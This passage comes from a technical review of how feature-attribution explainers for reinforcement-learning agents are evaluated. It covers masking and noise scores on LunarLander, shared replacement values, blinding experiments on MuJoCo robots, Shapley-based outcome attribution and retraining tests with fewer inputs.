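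| Measure | What the benchmark does | What it records | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (accuracy, important features masked) | Sets the $K$ most important features to zero | How often the policy still chooses the same action | Lower |
| AUM (accuracy, unimportant features masked) | Sets the $K$ least important features to zero | How often the policy still chooses the same action | Higher |
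| PGI (prediction gap, important features) | Adds a little Gaussian noise to the $K$ most important features | Average absolute change in the output | Higher |
| PGU (prediction gap, unimportant features) | Adds the same kind of noise to the $K$ least important features | Average absolute change in the output | Lower |
| RIS (relative input stability) | Changes the state slightly and explains it again | Largest relative change in the attributions | Lower |

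The stability measure compares the attributions $\phi$ in a state $x$ with those in nearby states $x'$:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\rVert,\ \epsilon\right)}.$$

The inner divisions apply to each feature separately, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The formula suits the lander poorly because its leg contacts are zero in flight, which makes their relative change undefined. An attribution that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 also counts as much as one that moves from 0.5 to 1.0. Constant attributions would get a perfect score of zero, however wrong they were.

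### A masking score for one lander state

Suppose a simple policy fires the main engine when

$$g=-2v_y-y-0.1$$

is above zero and does nothing otherwise. The lander is at height $y=0.4$, has a vertical speed of $v_y=-0.5$ and tilts by 0.1, which the policy ignores. This gives $g=0.5$, so the engine fires. Explainer A ranks vertical speed first, then height, then tilt. Explainer B ranks height first, then vertical speed, then tilt.

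| $K$ | A, most important set to zero | A, least important set to zero | B, most important set to zero | B, least important set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g=-0.5$, action changes | $g=0.5$, same action | $g=0.9$, same action | $g=0.5$, same action |
| 2 | $g=-0.1$, action changes | $g=0.9$, same action | $g=-0.1$, action changes | $g=-0.5$, action changes |
| 3 | $g=-0.1$, action changes | $g=-0.1$, action changes | $g=-0.1$, action changes | $g=-0.1$, action changes |
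| **Average agreement** | **0** | **0.67** | **0.33** | **0.33** |

The average over $K$ is a simple substitute for the area under the curve. Explainer A has an AIM of 0 and an AUM of 0.67, so it scores better on both.

Explainer B's equal scores suggest that its ranking may be no better than random. A random ranking is as likely to put a given set of features at the top as at the bottom, so on average its AIM equals its AUM and its PGI equals its PGU. The gap within each pair therefore shows whether an explainer does better than chance.

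### Results on the discrete lander

Xiong and colleagues trained a DQN agent, which estimates the return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They stopped when its average return over 100 episodes passed 220. They then applied seven explainers:

- TabularSHAP trains a tree-based model to predict the agent's actions and computes Shapley values for that model.
- TabularLIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the state.
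- Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP work backwards through the network. GradientSHAP combines integrated gradients with ideas from SHAP, and DeepSHAP divides the output layer by layer.
- Perturbation Saliency blurs features and measures the change across all actions. SARFA also perturbs features, but gives less weight to those that affect the actions it is not explaining.

| Explainer | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) | RIS (lower is better) |
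|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | **0.116** | **0.693** | 5.258 | 4.895 | 2.646 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 | **2.623** |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.963 | 4.317 | 3.134 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 | 2.800 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | **6.179** | **3.755** | 2.871 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.847 | 5.528 | 4.878 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 | 6.408 |

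TabularSHAP ranks first on both masking scores and fifth on both noise scores, while TabularLIME does the reverse. DeepSHAP ranks second or third on all four and has the best stability. Perturbation Saliency and SARFA do slightly worse than chance on both masking and noise scores.

The masking and noise scores conflict more on CartPole. TabularSHAP again has the best masking scores, 0.134 and 0.960, but its noise scores, 0.452 for the important features and 0.522 for the unimportant ones, are worse than chance.

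The results cover one agent per task and have no error bars, so small differences, such as the 0.004 between DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP on PGU, mean little.

### Why the winner changes

The masking scores depend on which action the agent chooses, while the noise scores depend on the size of an output. On LunarLander that output is presumably the DQN's estimate of the return, since it changes by about 5 and a probability can't change by more than 1.

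A feature can strongly affect the estimated return without affecting which action the agent chooses. Suppose the lander's height adds 5 to the estimate for every action, while its vertical speed adds 1 to the estimate for the main engine only. Height has the larger effect on the main engine's estimate, but only vertical speed can change the agent's choice. TabularSHAP's tree model learns from the agent's choices, so it should rank vertical speed first and do well on masking. An explainer of the estimated return should rank height first and do well on noise.

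The size of the alteration matters too. For the output $f=5\theta-2v_y$, consider a tilt of $\theta=0.02$ and a vertical speed of $-0.5$. Setting the tilt to zero changes the output by 0.1, and setting the speed to zero changes it by 1.0. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reverses the order, because it changes the output by an average of 0.40 when added to the tilt and 0.16 when added to the speed. The rankings differ because zero masking measures slope times value, whereas noise measures slope alone. TabularLIME concentrates on inputs near the original state, so its coefficients should resemble local slopes and therefore do well on the noise scores.

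Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average noise scores to the uncertainty that perturbations introduce, and argue that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis. But setting a feature to zero is also a perturbation, and usually a larger one. Their explanation of TabularLIME's success is more convincing. They say it does well because it explains the same target action that the noise scores measure, while Perturbation Saliency and SARFA do worse because they consider all actions. This last point fits Perturbation Saliency better than SARFA, which they describe elsewhere as specific to the chosen action.

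### Ranking rules and a copied policy

Attributions can be negative, so the "most important" features could be those with the largest absolute values or the largest signed values. Xiong and colleagues calculated every score both ways and kept the better result.

This choice can decide the outcome. Suppose three features contribute +0.5, +0.4 and −0.6 to $g$, and the constant is still −0.1. Then $g=0.2$ and the engine fires. The attributions are exactly right, but the two rules give opposite scores:

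| Ranking rule | Order of contributions | AIM | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | −0.6, +0.5, +0.4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Signed value | +0.5, +0.4, −0.6 | 0 | 0.67 |

Under the absolute rule, the benchmark first removes the feature that counts most strongly against firing the engine, so the engine keeps firing and the explainer looks wrong. The signed rule first removes the features that favor firing. Perturbation Saliency and SARFA produce only positive values, so both rules rank their features identically. These two explainers therefore get one attempt at a good score, while the other five get two. This could explain part of why Perturbation Saliency and SARFA score poorly on masking.

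Keeping the better result also means one explainer's masking and noise scores may come from different rankings. A user has to choose one ranking without knowing which will score better, so a benchmark should fix the ranking rule in advance or report both results.

Like zero replacement values, zero masking can't change a leg contact that is already zero in flight. An explainer that correctly ranks the leg contact first would therefore lose a step on AIM. If integrated gradients started from zero, as it often does by default, zero masking should have helped it. TabularSHAP still beat integrated gradients, which suggests that explaining the agent's choice mattered more on the lander than using the same replacement value as the mask.

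TabularSHAP raises a different problem because it explains a copy of the policy. The masking scores are computed by running the original network, so they penalise some copying errors. A benchmark should still report how often the copy and the agent choose the same action in episodes the copy was not trained on. Qian and colleagues also compare returns, which is useful because small disagreements can accumulate until the lander crashes.

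A high agreement rate can be uninformative when one action dominates. In Xiong and colleagues' Flappy Bird data, the agent does nothing roughly ten times as often as it flaps, so a copy that never flaps would agree with it 91% of the time. Reporting agreement separately for each action would reveal this. Even perfect agreement on logged states doesn't guarantee correct attributions, because policies that act identically can rely on different features.

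Xiong and colleagues proposed TabularSHAP in the same paper as the benchmark. They published their code and ran every method with its default settings, so other researchers can check the results. But their choices of masking value and ranking rule affect the comparison, so an independent test with other choices would be stronger evidence for their method.

### When the score and the explainer share a replacement value

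A linear policy shows, without any approximation error, how an explainer benefits from using the same replacement value as the score. In the earlier example, $a=2x_1+x_2$, the state is (1, 1) and the features have means of 0.9 and 0. An explainer that replaces features with zeros ranks $x_1$ first, and one that replaces them with their means ranks $x_2$ first. The table shows how much the action changes when a score alters each explainer's top feature.

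| How the score alters the top feature | Zero-based explainer ($x_1$) | Mean-based explainer ($x_2$) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with zero | 2 | 1 | Zero-based |
| Replaces it with its mean | 0.2 | 1 | Mean-based |
| Adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Zero-based |

Each explainer scores better than the other on the test that uses its own replacement value. Both compute their attributions exactly, so these results cannot be used to judge which is more accurate.

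Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied this effect on image classifiers. The paper is dated June 2024 and appeared online in December 2025. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image network, with 11 ways of replacing pixels and 14,000 explanations. They used two common scores:

- Deletion replaces pixels from most to least important and adds up the network's output for the class at each step. A faithful ranking should make the output fall quickly.
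- Insertion starts with a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. A faithful ranking should make the output rise quickly.

The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on what replaced the removed parts of the image. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Picard and colleagues measured closeness by the distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. They argue that insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly turn a strange image back into a normal one.

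Another group had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to reduce the dependence on what replaces the masked features. Picard and colleagues tested this with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and the ranking still changed with the replacement.

Picard and colleagues also analysed a linear model with weights $w_j$. If deletion replaces features with zero, removing feature $j$ lowers the output by $w_jx_j$, so the best ranking is by $w_jx_j$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline produces this ranking, as does occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time. If deletion instead adds noise, the change depends only on $w_j$. They conclude that noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

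Their proof for noise has the wrong sign. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises the output when the weight is positive, and ranking the largest weights first gives the worst deletion score. The conclusion does hold for a score like PGI, which measures the size of the change. If $T$ is the set of altered features and the noise has standard deviation $s$, the expected change in a linear output is

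$$\mathbb E\,|f(x)-f(x')|=s\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\sqrt{\sum_{j\in T}w_j^2}.$$

The feature values do not appear in this formula, so ranking by the absolute size of the gradient is optimal in every state.

### How far the image results carry over to control

The linear results apply to any list of numbers, including a lander's observation. The 80% figure does not apply to the lander, because it depends on the network, the images and the replacements, and the lander has eight features where an image has thousands of pixels. A benchmark should measure the equivalent figure for its own task by putting the features on a common scale and finding the distance from each altered state to the nearest logged state.

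Control tasks have an advantage here because evaluators can take realistic replacement values from the log. But Picard and colleagues warn that realistic replacements can put back the information that masking is meant to remove. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the background is masked, an image generator fills it with more snow, so the classifier's output barely changes and the background looks unimportant.

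Conditional replacement can do the same on a control task. In the earlier example with two identical features, filling in a hidden $x_1$ from $x_2$ restores its original value, so the score shows no effect from $x_1$, the only feature the policy uses. Marginal replacement would reveal the effect.

Picard and colleagues propose replacing masked pixels with those of an image optimised to make the network's last hidden layer zero. This removed information more efficiently than the other replacements while staying closer to the training data. In a control policy, zero activations would leave only the output layer's constant, which could be a meaningful command such as half throttle. The idea needs testing on control tasks before a benchmark relies on it.

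### Scores for continuous actions

Two continuous commands are almost never exactly equal, so a count of unchanged actions is useless. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of financial language, instead uses the average absolute change in a numerical output after removing the $k$ most important features. For action dimension $i$ of a control policy, this becomes

$$M_i(K)=\frac{1}{N\sigma_i}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb E_{x'\sim B}\Bigl|a_i\bigl(x^{(n)}\bigr)-a_i\bigl(x'_T,\,x^{(n)}_{\bar T}\bigr)\Bigr|,$$

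where $T$ contains the $K$ features that the explainer ranks highest for that action in that state. Their replacement values come together from one background state $x'$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the command. Running the same calculation on the $K$ lowest-ranked features gives the counterpart of AUM, for which a small change is better.

In the earlier lander example, the policy's main-engine command is 0.3. Hiding height changes the command by 0.6, hiding vertical speed by 0.4, and hiding both by 0.7. If the command's standard deviation is 0.5, an explainer that ranks height first scores 1.2 at $K=1$ and 1.4 at $K=2$, an average of 1.3. One that ranks vertical speed first scores 0.8 and 1.4, an average of 1.1.

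Several details need fixing in advance:

- **Cancelling effects.** *Shapley in Context* expects the change to grow with the number of removed features, but it need not. With contributions of −0.6, +0.5 and +0.4, removing them in that order changes the output by 0.6, then 0.1, then 0.3. A falling curve is therefore no proof of a bad ranking.
- **Where to average.** Suppose a command equals the tilt, the lander is level and the background tilts are −0.5 and 0.5. The average command after replacement is zero, so the average has not changed, but each replacement changes the command by 0.5. KernelSHAP explains the average, so a score that also averages first is closer to KernelSHAP's assumptions.
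- **Noise.** The noise should be a fixed fraction of each feature's standard deviation, because the lander's units are inconsistent. A benchmark should flip the leg contacts instead of adding noise to them.
- **Stability.** *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* divides the change in the attributions by the change in the model's output plus a small constant. This avoids RIS's division by zero-valued features and does not penalise an explainer merely because the policy reacts sharply.

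A benchmark should score every explainer with at least two replacement rules and include a random ranking. On LunarLander, researchers can also find the best possible ranking, because the outputs for all 256 coalitions determine the masking score of each of the 40,320 possible orders. They can then report how much of the gap between the random and best scores each explainer closes.

The comparison should also include a simple method that replaces one feature at a time. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two Shapley approximations and a learned mask on database prediction tasks. It often matched the Shapley methods with much less computation. Most methods ranked columns similarly when the model predicted a number, but agreed much less when it predicted a category. If the same is true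 of control policies, explainers will differ less on the continuous version of LunarLander than on the discrete one, and Xiong and colleagues' ranking may not carry over.

No single attribution method is likely to rank first on every task and score. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a controlled benchmark on tabular data, found that no method performed best in all conditions.

### Clarity to people

An explanation with better scores is not necessarily more useful to people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, from April 2026, compared eight definitions of the Shapley value on five risk datasets, such as credit applications and card fraud. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases.

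Zero replacement had the best average deletion score, 0.11, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for the other definitions, although the scores varied a lot. Participants nevertheless rated it confusing, and their odds of rating it "clear" were 0.57 times the average. None of the definitions reliably made participants' decisions more accurate, but several made participants more confident. Better scores did not predict greater clarity or confidence.

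The study does not state which value its deletion score inserts. If it was zero, the success of zero replacement would be another case of an explainer and its score sharing an assumption. The study also used neural networks to approximate the attributions quickly, and they approximated some definitions better than others. With zero replacement, the top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run in 90% of cases, compared with 63% for conditional replacement. Some of the differences between definitions may therefore be estimation error.

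Masking scores can still be useful tests of faithfulness despite these results, because an explanation can describe a model correctly yet confuse its readers. The study recommends the scores for debugging but warns against using them to measure how useful explanations are to people.

### Predicting what the policy will do

Another kind of test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the policy's decision in a new state. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built such a test in May 2026 around Crafter, a survival game. They trained three policies with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question such as why the agent made a pickaxe. Scoring works as follows:

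1. A language model reads the written explanation and derives five predictions from it. Each consists of an edit to the state and the action the policy should then take.
2. The benchmark makes the edits and runs the policy.
3. The score is the share of predictions that match the policy's actual action.

Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, drafts an explanation with tools that include SHAP, tests its claims by editing the state and running the policy, and removes those that fail. The language model proposes the tests, but the policy's behaviour determines whether a claim passes. FAX scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative and 0.18 for a version that reconsidered its draft without these tests.

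FAX and the benchmark both edit states and run the policy, which gives FAX an advantage. This advantage is less artificial than a shared replacement value, because a claim that passes the check does describe the policy's behaviour. But the comparison gave no other method the same number of extra policy runs without the targeted checks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came simply from having more information. Each explanation also generates its own tests, so one that makes only simple claims may get easier tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they did not check the results with human observers.

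Prior knowledge can inflate such scores too. On three familiar tabular datasets, a language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX's 0.70. It could often predict the classifier's behaviour from general knowledge. A language model could probably predict much of a lander's behaviour similarly, so a benchmark needs agents that behave unusually and a condition without explanations.

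The infidelity measure tests numerical attributions as predictions, without a language model. If features $T$ take their replacement values, the predicted fall in the command is $\sum_{j\in T}\phi_j$. Every explainer should be tested on the same altered states, so that none generates its own tests. The choice of coalitions still matters, because KernelSHAP's regression minimises a weighted version of the error in this prediction. A score with the same replacement rule and weights would therefore favour KernelSHAP.

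*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a test that avoids masking. A coding agent uses one explanation method to try to repair a deliberately broken control agent, and the method's score is how well the repaired agent performs. One planned fault is a temperature sensor in a data centre that reads 5°C too high. A baseline without an explanation method would show how much the coding agent can repair unaided. The paper describes the design but reports no results.

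Xiong and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. A game character attacked twice before using a special move, when experts would attack once. TabularSHAP attributed the delay mainly to an input that marked the move as unavailable. The developers traced this to a programming error, and fixing it solved the problem. The case shows that TabularSHAP can be useful, but the developers did not try the other six explainers on the same fault.

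## Does hiding an observation that ranks as important harm the agent?

Hiding an important observation usually lowers the agent's return, but the importance ranking predicts the drop much better on some tasks than on others. Masking scores measure only how the action changes, so in their second experiment Engelhardt and colleagues hid one observation at a time for whole episodes, which they call blinding, and measured the return.

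### The blinding experiment

The experiment used the same six agents as the test of background sizes:

1. Run the agent for 10 episodes and draw 1,000 background states from them for KernelSHAP.
2. Explain 1,000 random states from 10 other episodes.
3. Combine the attributions into one importance per feature, using the scaled average described earlier.
4. Fix one feature at its mean over the explained states and run the agent for 100 episodes. Repeat this for every feature.
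5. Compute the correlation between the features' importance and the blinded agents' average returns.

If important features matter for the return, the correlation should be negative.

| Task | Features | Correlation | Share of variance explained | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 83% | −0.98 to −0.57 |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.829 | 69% | −0.97 to −0.30 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 | 47% | −0.88 to −0.31 |
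| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 31% | −0.77 to −0.22 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 28% | −0.81 to −0.07 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.1% | −0.62 to 0.58 |

The intervals come from a standard formula that treats the features as independent observations. All except Hopper's exclude zero. Engelhardt and colleagues note that the correlation is strongest on the simpler tasks, but the data are too limited to rank the tasks, because each task has only one agent and the intervals for LunarLander and Ant overlap almost completely.

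Even when a feature's importance rank clearly correlates with the return lost by hiding it, there are many exceptions. On the more complex robots, hiding a low-ranked feature often reduced the return more than hiding a higher-ranked one.

### Hopper with and without retraining

On Hopper, hiding any one of the 11 features cut the return drastically and by almost the same amount. Importance can only correlate strongly with the loss in return if both vary, so the Hopper result is little evidence of whether the importance ranking is correct.

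Early termination helps explain why the returns were so similar. The intact agent earns about 3,660 points in 1,000 steps, or 3.7 per step. At that rate, an agent that falls after 100 steps earns about 370 points whichever feature is hidden, so the return mostly measures how long the robot stayed upright.

Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether the task itself requires every feature or only the original agent does. They trained new TQC agents on Hopper, each with one feature set to zero throughout training and evaluation. None matched the original agent, but for eight of the 11 features, the new agent's return was at least about 3,000 (82% of the original agent's return). The exceptions were the thigh angle, the torso angle and the foot's angular velocity.

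Most of Hopper's features are therefore useful but replaceable if the agent trains without them from the start. The original agent had learned to use all 11 and could not adapt when one froze. The three exceptions are less certain, because a poor result could come from an unlucky training run rather than from the loss of an indispensable feature.

The original agent's importance ranking correlated with the retrained agents' returns at 0.205. Engelhardt and colleagues did not expect a relationship, because the ranking describes a different policy.

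### Swimmer's two-peaked returns

Engelhardt and colleagues found that for most of Swimmer's features, hiding the feature gave very consistent returns. Hiding the front tip's angle, however, split the returns into a high group and a low group.

To swim, the robot has to move its rear rotor to the side opposite the front tip. The tip's angular velocity does not reveal which side that is, so the blinded agent has to guess. If it guesses wrong, the robot stops moving. It probably stays stopped because a motionless robot keeps producing the same observation, and a deterministic policy responds to that observation with the same command each time.

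An average return can hide a split between episodes that succeed and episodes that fail. If half the episodes earned 350 points and half earned 20, the average would be 185. An agent that always swims at half speed could have the same average, but it would depend on the feature in a different way. A benchmark should therefore plot the returns of individual episodes and report how many failed.

Two-peaked returns also require more episodes. In this example the standard deviation is 165, so the average of 10 episodes has a standard error of 52 points, compared with 16.5 for 100 episodes.

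### Why losses from single features cannot be added

Engelhardt and colleagues also found that hiding several features together often made the agent fail completely, even when hiding each one alone had done little. This happens when the features can substitute for each other. When the agent needs all of them at once, hiding any one does about as much harm as hiding them all. The table shows both cases for an invented agent with two features.

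| Features hidden | Return if either feature is enough | Return if the agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 |
| First | 300 | 0 |
| Second | 300 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of the two single losses** | **0** | **600** |
| **Actual loss from hiding both** | **300** | **300** |

Hopper resembles the last column. If hiding each of its 11 features lowers the score by 3,000 points, the losses add up to 33,000 points, nine times the most the agent could lose.

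In the notation of the Shapley formula, with the return as the payoff $v$, blinding measures only

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

the loss when feature $i$ is missing and all others are present. For the lander, this is one of the 128 differences that make up a feature's Shapley value, and it has a weight of 1/8. Averaging over all coalitions gives each feature in the table 150 points in both cases, which does add up to the joint loss.

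Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that SHAP's inability to handle interactions between features may explain the surprising breakdowns. Shapley values do include interactions, but they divide them among the features, so a single ranking can't show which features depend on each other. The experiment also compares importance, which describes changes in the action over many coalitions of features, with the blinded return, which describes the outcome of just one coalition.

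### How blinding can mislead

A feature can have little effect on the action and still be essential for the return. Engelhardt and colleagues watched episodes in which hiding a low-ranked feature caused a large loss. In every one, the robot fell over or left the range of states that the task permits.

A simple model shows how a small error can do this. Let $d_t$ be the robot's deviation from its normal movement at step $t$, and suppose that hiding a feature adds an error $\varepsilon$ at every step:

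$$d_{t+1}=\lambda d_t+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose hiding an observation adds $\varepsilon$ to the robot's deviation from its normal movement at each step, and the existing deviation is multiplied by $\lambda$. If $\lambda=0.9$, the robot partly corrects itself and the deviation levels off at $10\varepsilon$. If $\lambda=1.1$, the deviation grows to about $1{,}160\varepsilon$ after 50 steps. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, these deviations are 0.01 and 1.16, yet an attribution method could give the observation the same small score in both cases.

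Importance scores can also be too low for features that matter mainly in emergencies. Suppose a hopping robot corrects its balance with a torque of five times its lean in radians. In a normal run, the lean differs from its average by about 0.02 radians, so its attribution is about 0.1. If the agent can't observe the lean, the robot may tip to 0.2 radians, where it would need a torque of 1.0, the maximum. The intact agent's log contains few such states, so they barely affect the importance score.

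Hiding a feature that ranks as important may not harm the agent. For example, if a lander's tilt only moves the side-booster command within its dead zone, where the boosters don't fire, hiding the tilt changes the command without affecting the flight.

Replacing the feature with a constant can also produce inputs the agent never saw in training. With its height fixed at 0.6, a lander that has touched down observes two leg contacts while apparently high above the pad. If it then fires its engine, the loss of return may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. KernelSHAP draws its replacement values from many background states, so the importance and the blinded return are calculated with different replacement rules.

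Two controls would help to separate these effects:

- **Other constants.** The researcher can repeat the test with several values from the log. If the return depends heavily on the value, the loss is partly due to the constant.
- **Noise in the commands.** The researcher can leave every feature visible and add random errors to the commands, as large as the changes that hiding the feature causes. If this costs as much return, the task is sensitive to any error of that size.

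Retraining the agent without the feature avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it only shows whether the task can be done without the feature. The original agent may still have relied on it heavily. Beechey and colleagues point out that training on partial observations may not converge. Even if it does, the new policy solves a different optimisation problem, so it won't necessarily act as the original agent would without the feature.

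### Attributing the return directly

Instead of explaining the action and checking the result against the return, a researcher can make the return the payoff. SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), the framework of Beechey and colleagues, does this in the outcome game introduced earlier. For a state $s$ and a coalition $C$ of visible features, the payoff is

$$\tilde v_s(C)=\mathbb E_{\mu}\bigl[G_t\mid S_t=s\bigr],$$

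where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards and $\mu$ is a modified policy. In state $s$, the modified policy acts on the features in $C$ alone, choosing each action with its average probability over the states that match them. In every other state it is the original policy.

As in the road-sign example, a feature can have a large attribution for the agent's behaviour and none for the outcome. In the 2025 paper's small version of Mastermind, every first guess is equally good. The empty row where the agent will place its guess gets large attributions for the agent's choice, but no feature gets any for the expected return.

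Attributions can also be negative. Beechey and colleagues (2023) analysed an agent that drives a taxi to a passenger and then to a destination. Before the pickup, observing the destination lowered the expected return, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination first. An average of absolute attributions, such as the importance measure in the blinding experiment, cannot show that a feature harms the agent.

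On a board game the agent may return to state $s$, and the features are hidden again each time. On a continuous task, an exact state almost never recurs, so the features are hidden for a single time step. For the lander, the calculation would go as follows:

1. Restore the simulator to the state being explained.
2. For each of the 256 coalitions, compute the average action given the visible features.
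3. Apply that action for one step, then let the original policy finish the episode.
4. Average the returns over several runs and compute the Shapley values.

One unusual command out of 1,000 may hardly lower HalfCheetah's score, even if the robot could not run without the hidden feature. Hiding features for one step is therefore better for finding critical moments, such as the last steps before touchdown, than for finding features the agent needs all the time. Hiding them for a fixed number of steps, such as the length of one stride, would be a useful compromise.

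The 2023 paper also has a global version, which hides the features in every state. This version is the closest counterpart to blinding, but it differs from it in several ways.

| | Blinding | Local outcome attribution | Global outcome attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where features are hidden | Every state in the episode | The explained state | Every state |
| What is hidden | One feature at a time | Every combination of features | Every combination of features |
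| How the agent acts | The policy receives a constant | Average behaviour in matching states | Average behaviour in matching states |
| Episodes needed on the lander | 800 | At least 256,000 for 1,000 states | 25,600 |

The blinding and global attribution numbers are based on 100 episodes per combination, run from the usual starting positions. The paper defines global attribution as an average over the states the agent visits, because averaging over starting positions alone would give them too much weight.

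An observation can help the agent on average but harm it in particular states. In one small gridworld from the 2023 paper, observing the vertical coordinate makes the agent less likely to choose the correct move in one square. But the vertical coordinate's global contribution is positive, at 0.64, compared with 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate.

Continuous actions raise a difficulty that discrete ones don't. Suppose Swimmer's policy commands +1 when the tip is on one side and −1 when it's on the other. If the tip's angle is hidden, the average command is 0, which the agent wouldn't use on either side. The 2025 paper proposes a bell curve centred on this average for continuous tasks and leaves the details to future work. The 2023 paper's approximation instead draws a random matching state and uses the policy's action there. On Swimmer this would produce +1 or −1, which is closer to guessing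 the tip's side.

The main obstacle to using these methods is the amount of computation they require. Beechey and Şimşek note that every pair of a state and a coalition requires its own estimate of a return. Their FastSVERL method therefore trains one network for all pairs, with the explained state and the coalition as extra inputs. Old episodes may contain few examples of the agent acting on partial information, so they are of limited use for training the network. Collecting new episodes solves this but requires more simulation.

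### Retraining a quadruped with fewer inputs

Another way to test a ranking is to train new agents on only the top-ranked features. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* with a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, which learned to get up after a fall, trot and bound. Its 64 inputs formed nine groups, including joint positions, foot contacts and joint torques.

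Yu and colleagues computed importance with integrated gradients, using zero as the replacement value for every input and 25 steps along the path. For each input, they summed the absolute attributions over the robot's 12 commands. They then subtracted the overall average, set negative results to zero, and averaged the rest over time and within each group.

Four groups of observations accounted for around 80% of the total importance: joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's linear velocity, and its angular velocity. The ranking varied only slightly over 12 trials per skill. The new agents received only the groups that ranked as important for their own skill.

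| Skill | Groups kept | Inputs, including a gait clock | Performance relative to the full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Joint positions, gravity direction | 15 (no clock) | 94.7% |
| Trotting | The same plus linear velocity | 20 | 99.1% |
| Bounding | All four | 23 | 93.7% |

The gait clock is a pair of inputs that encode where the agent is in its stride. Yu and colleagues left it out of the ranking, although it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding when they included it.

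Yu and colleagues also trained agents on the five low-ranked groups alone. These agents reached only 11.7% of the full agent's forward speed when trotting and 5.9% when bounding. For getting up, one such agent performed about as well as the full agent. They report that training succeeded significantly less often in this case, but they don't give a success rate in the text.

The high-ranked groups are clearly enough for these skills, and the low-ranked groups are not enough for the two gaits. These results are weaker evidence for the ranking itself, for several reasons.

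The agents with fewer inputs started each training episode from poses that Yu and colleagues had chosen to suit the skill, whereas the agents with all inputs started from random poses. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of removing inputs with the effect of better starting poses.

The performance score is also lenient. It averages five measures: speed, heading accuracy, body height, body orientation and joint torque. A trotting robot that matched the full agent on the last three but had the low-ranked agent's speed (11.7%) and heading accuracy (57.3%) would still score 74%.

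Zero is a poor replacement value for this robot. The gravity input is a direction with length 1, so three zeros do not describe any orientation. The A1's knees bend between 52.5° and 154.5°, so they never reach zero. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's slope by its distance from the replacement value, so inputs that stay far from zero can get large attributions even if they hardly vary. This favours joint positions and gravity direction, two of the four groups that ranked highest.

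Subtracting the average exaggerates the differences further. If three inputs have attributions of 4, 1 and 1, the first has 67% of the total. The average is 2, so after subtracting it and setting negative values to zero, the attributions are 2, 0 and 0, and the first input has 100%.

A fairer test would compare the four chosen groups with other sets of four. There are 126 ways to choose four groups out of nine, and some of the other 125 may work just as well. For example, foot contact ranked low, but it correlates with the gait clock. Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent may make little use of foot contact because of the clock.

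### Using an explanation to improve a policy

Blinding tests whether an agent does worse without an observation that the explanation ranks as important. Another test could be whether the explanation helps improve the agent. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, July 2026) tried this with if-then rules that imitate a trained policy.

Each ORCAID rule has a condition and a formula for the action. The condition compares weighted sums of features with thresholds, and the formula is linear, so its coefficients describe how each feature affects the action in that region. The method works in four steps:

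1. Log the agent's states, group similar ones and add a little noise, so that common situations don't dominate.
2. Split the states into regions in which a linear formula fits the policy's actions well.
3. Merge neighbouring regions whose formulas are similar, and drop features that contribute little.
4. Run the rules in the task, ask the original policy what it would have done, and refit the rules where the two differ most.

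Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine tasks: LunarLander, Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Mountain Car, Reacher and three pendulum tasks. They trained three agents per task with the DDPG algorithm and fitted three sets of rules to each agent. They measured the return over 1,000 episodes per set.

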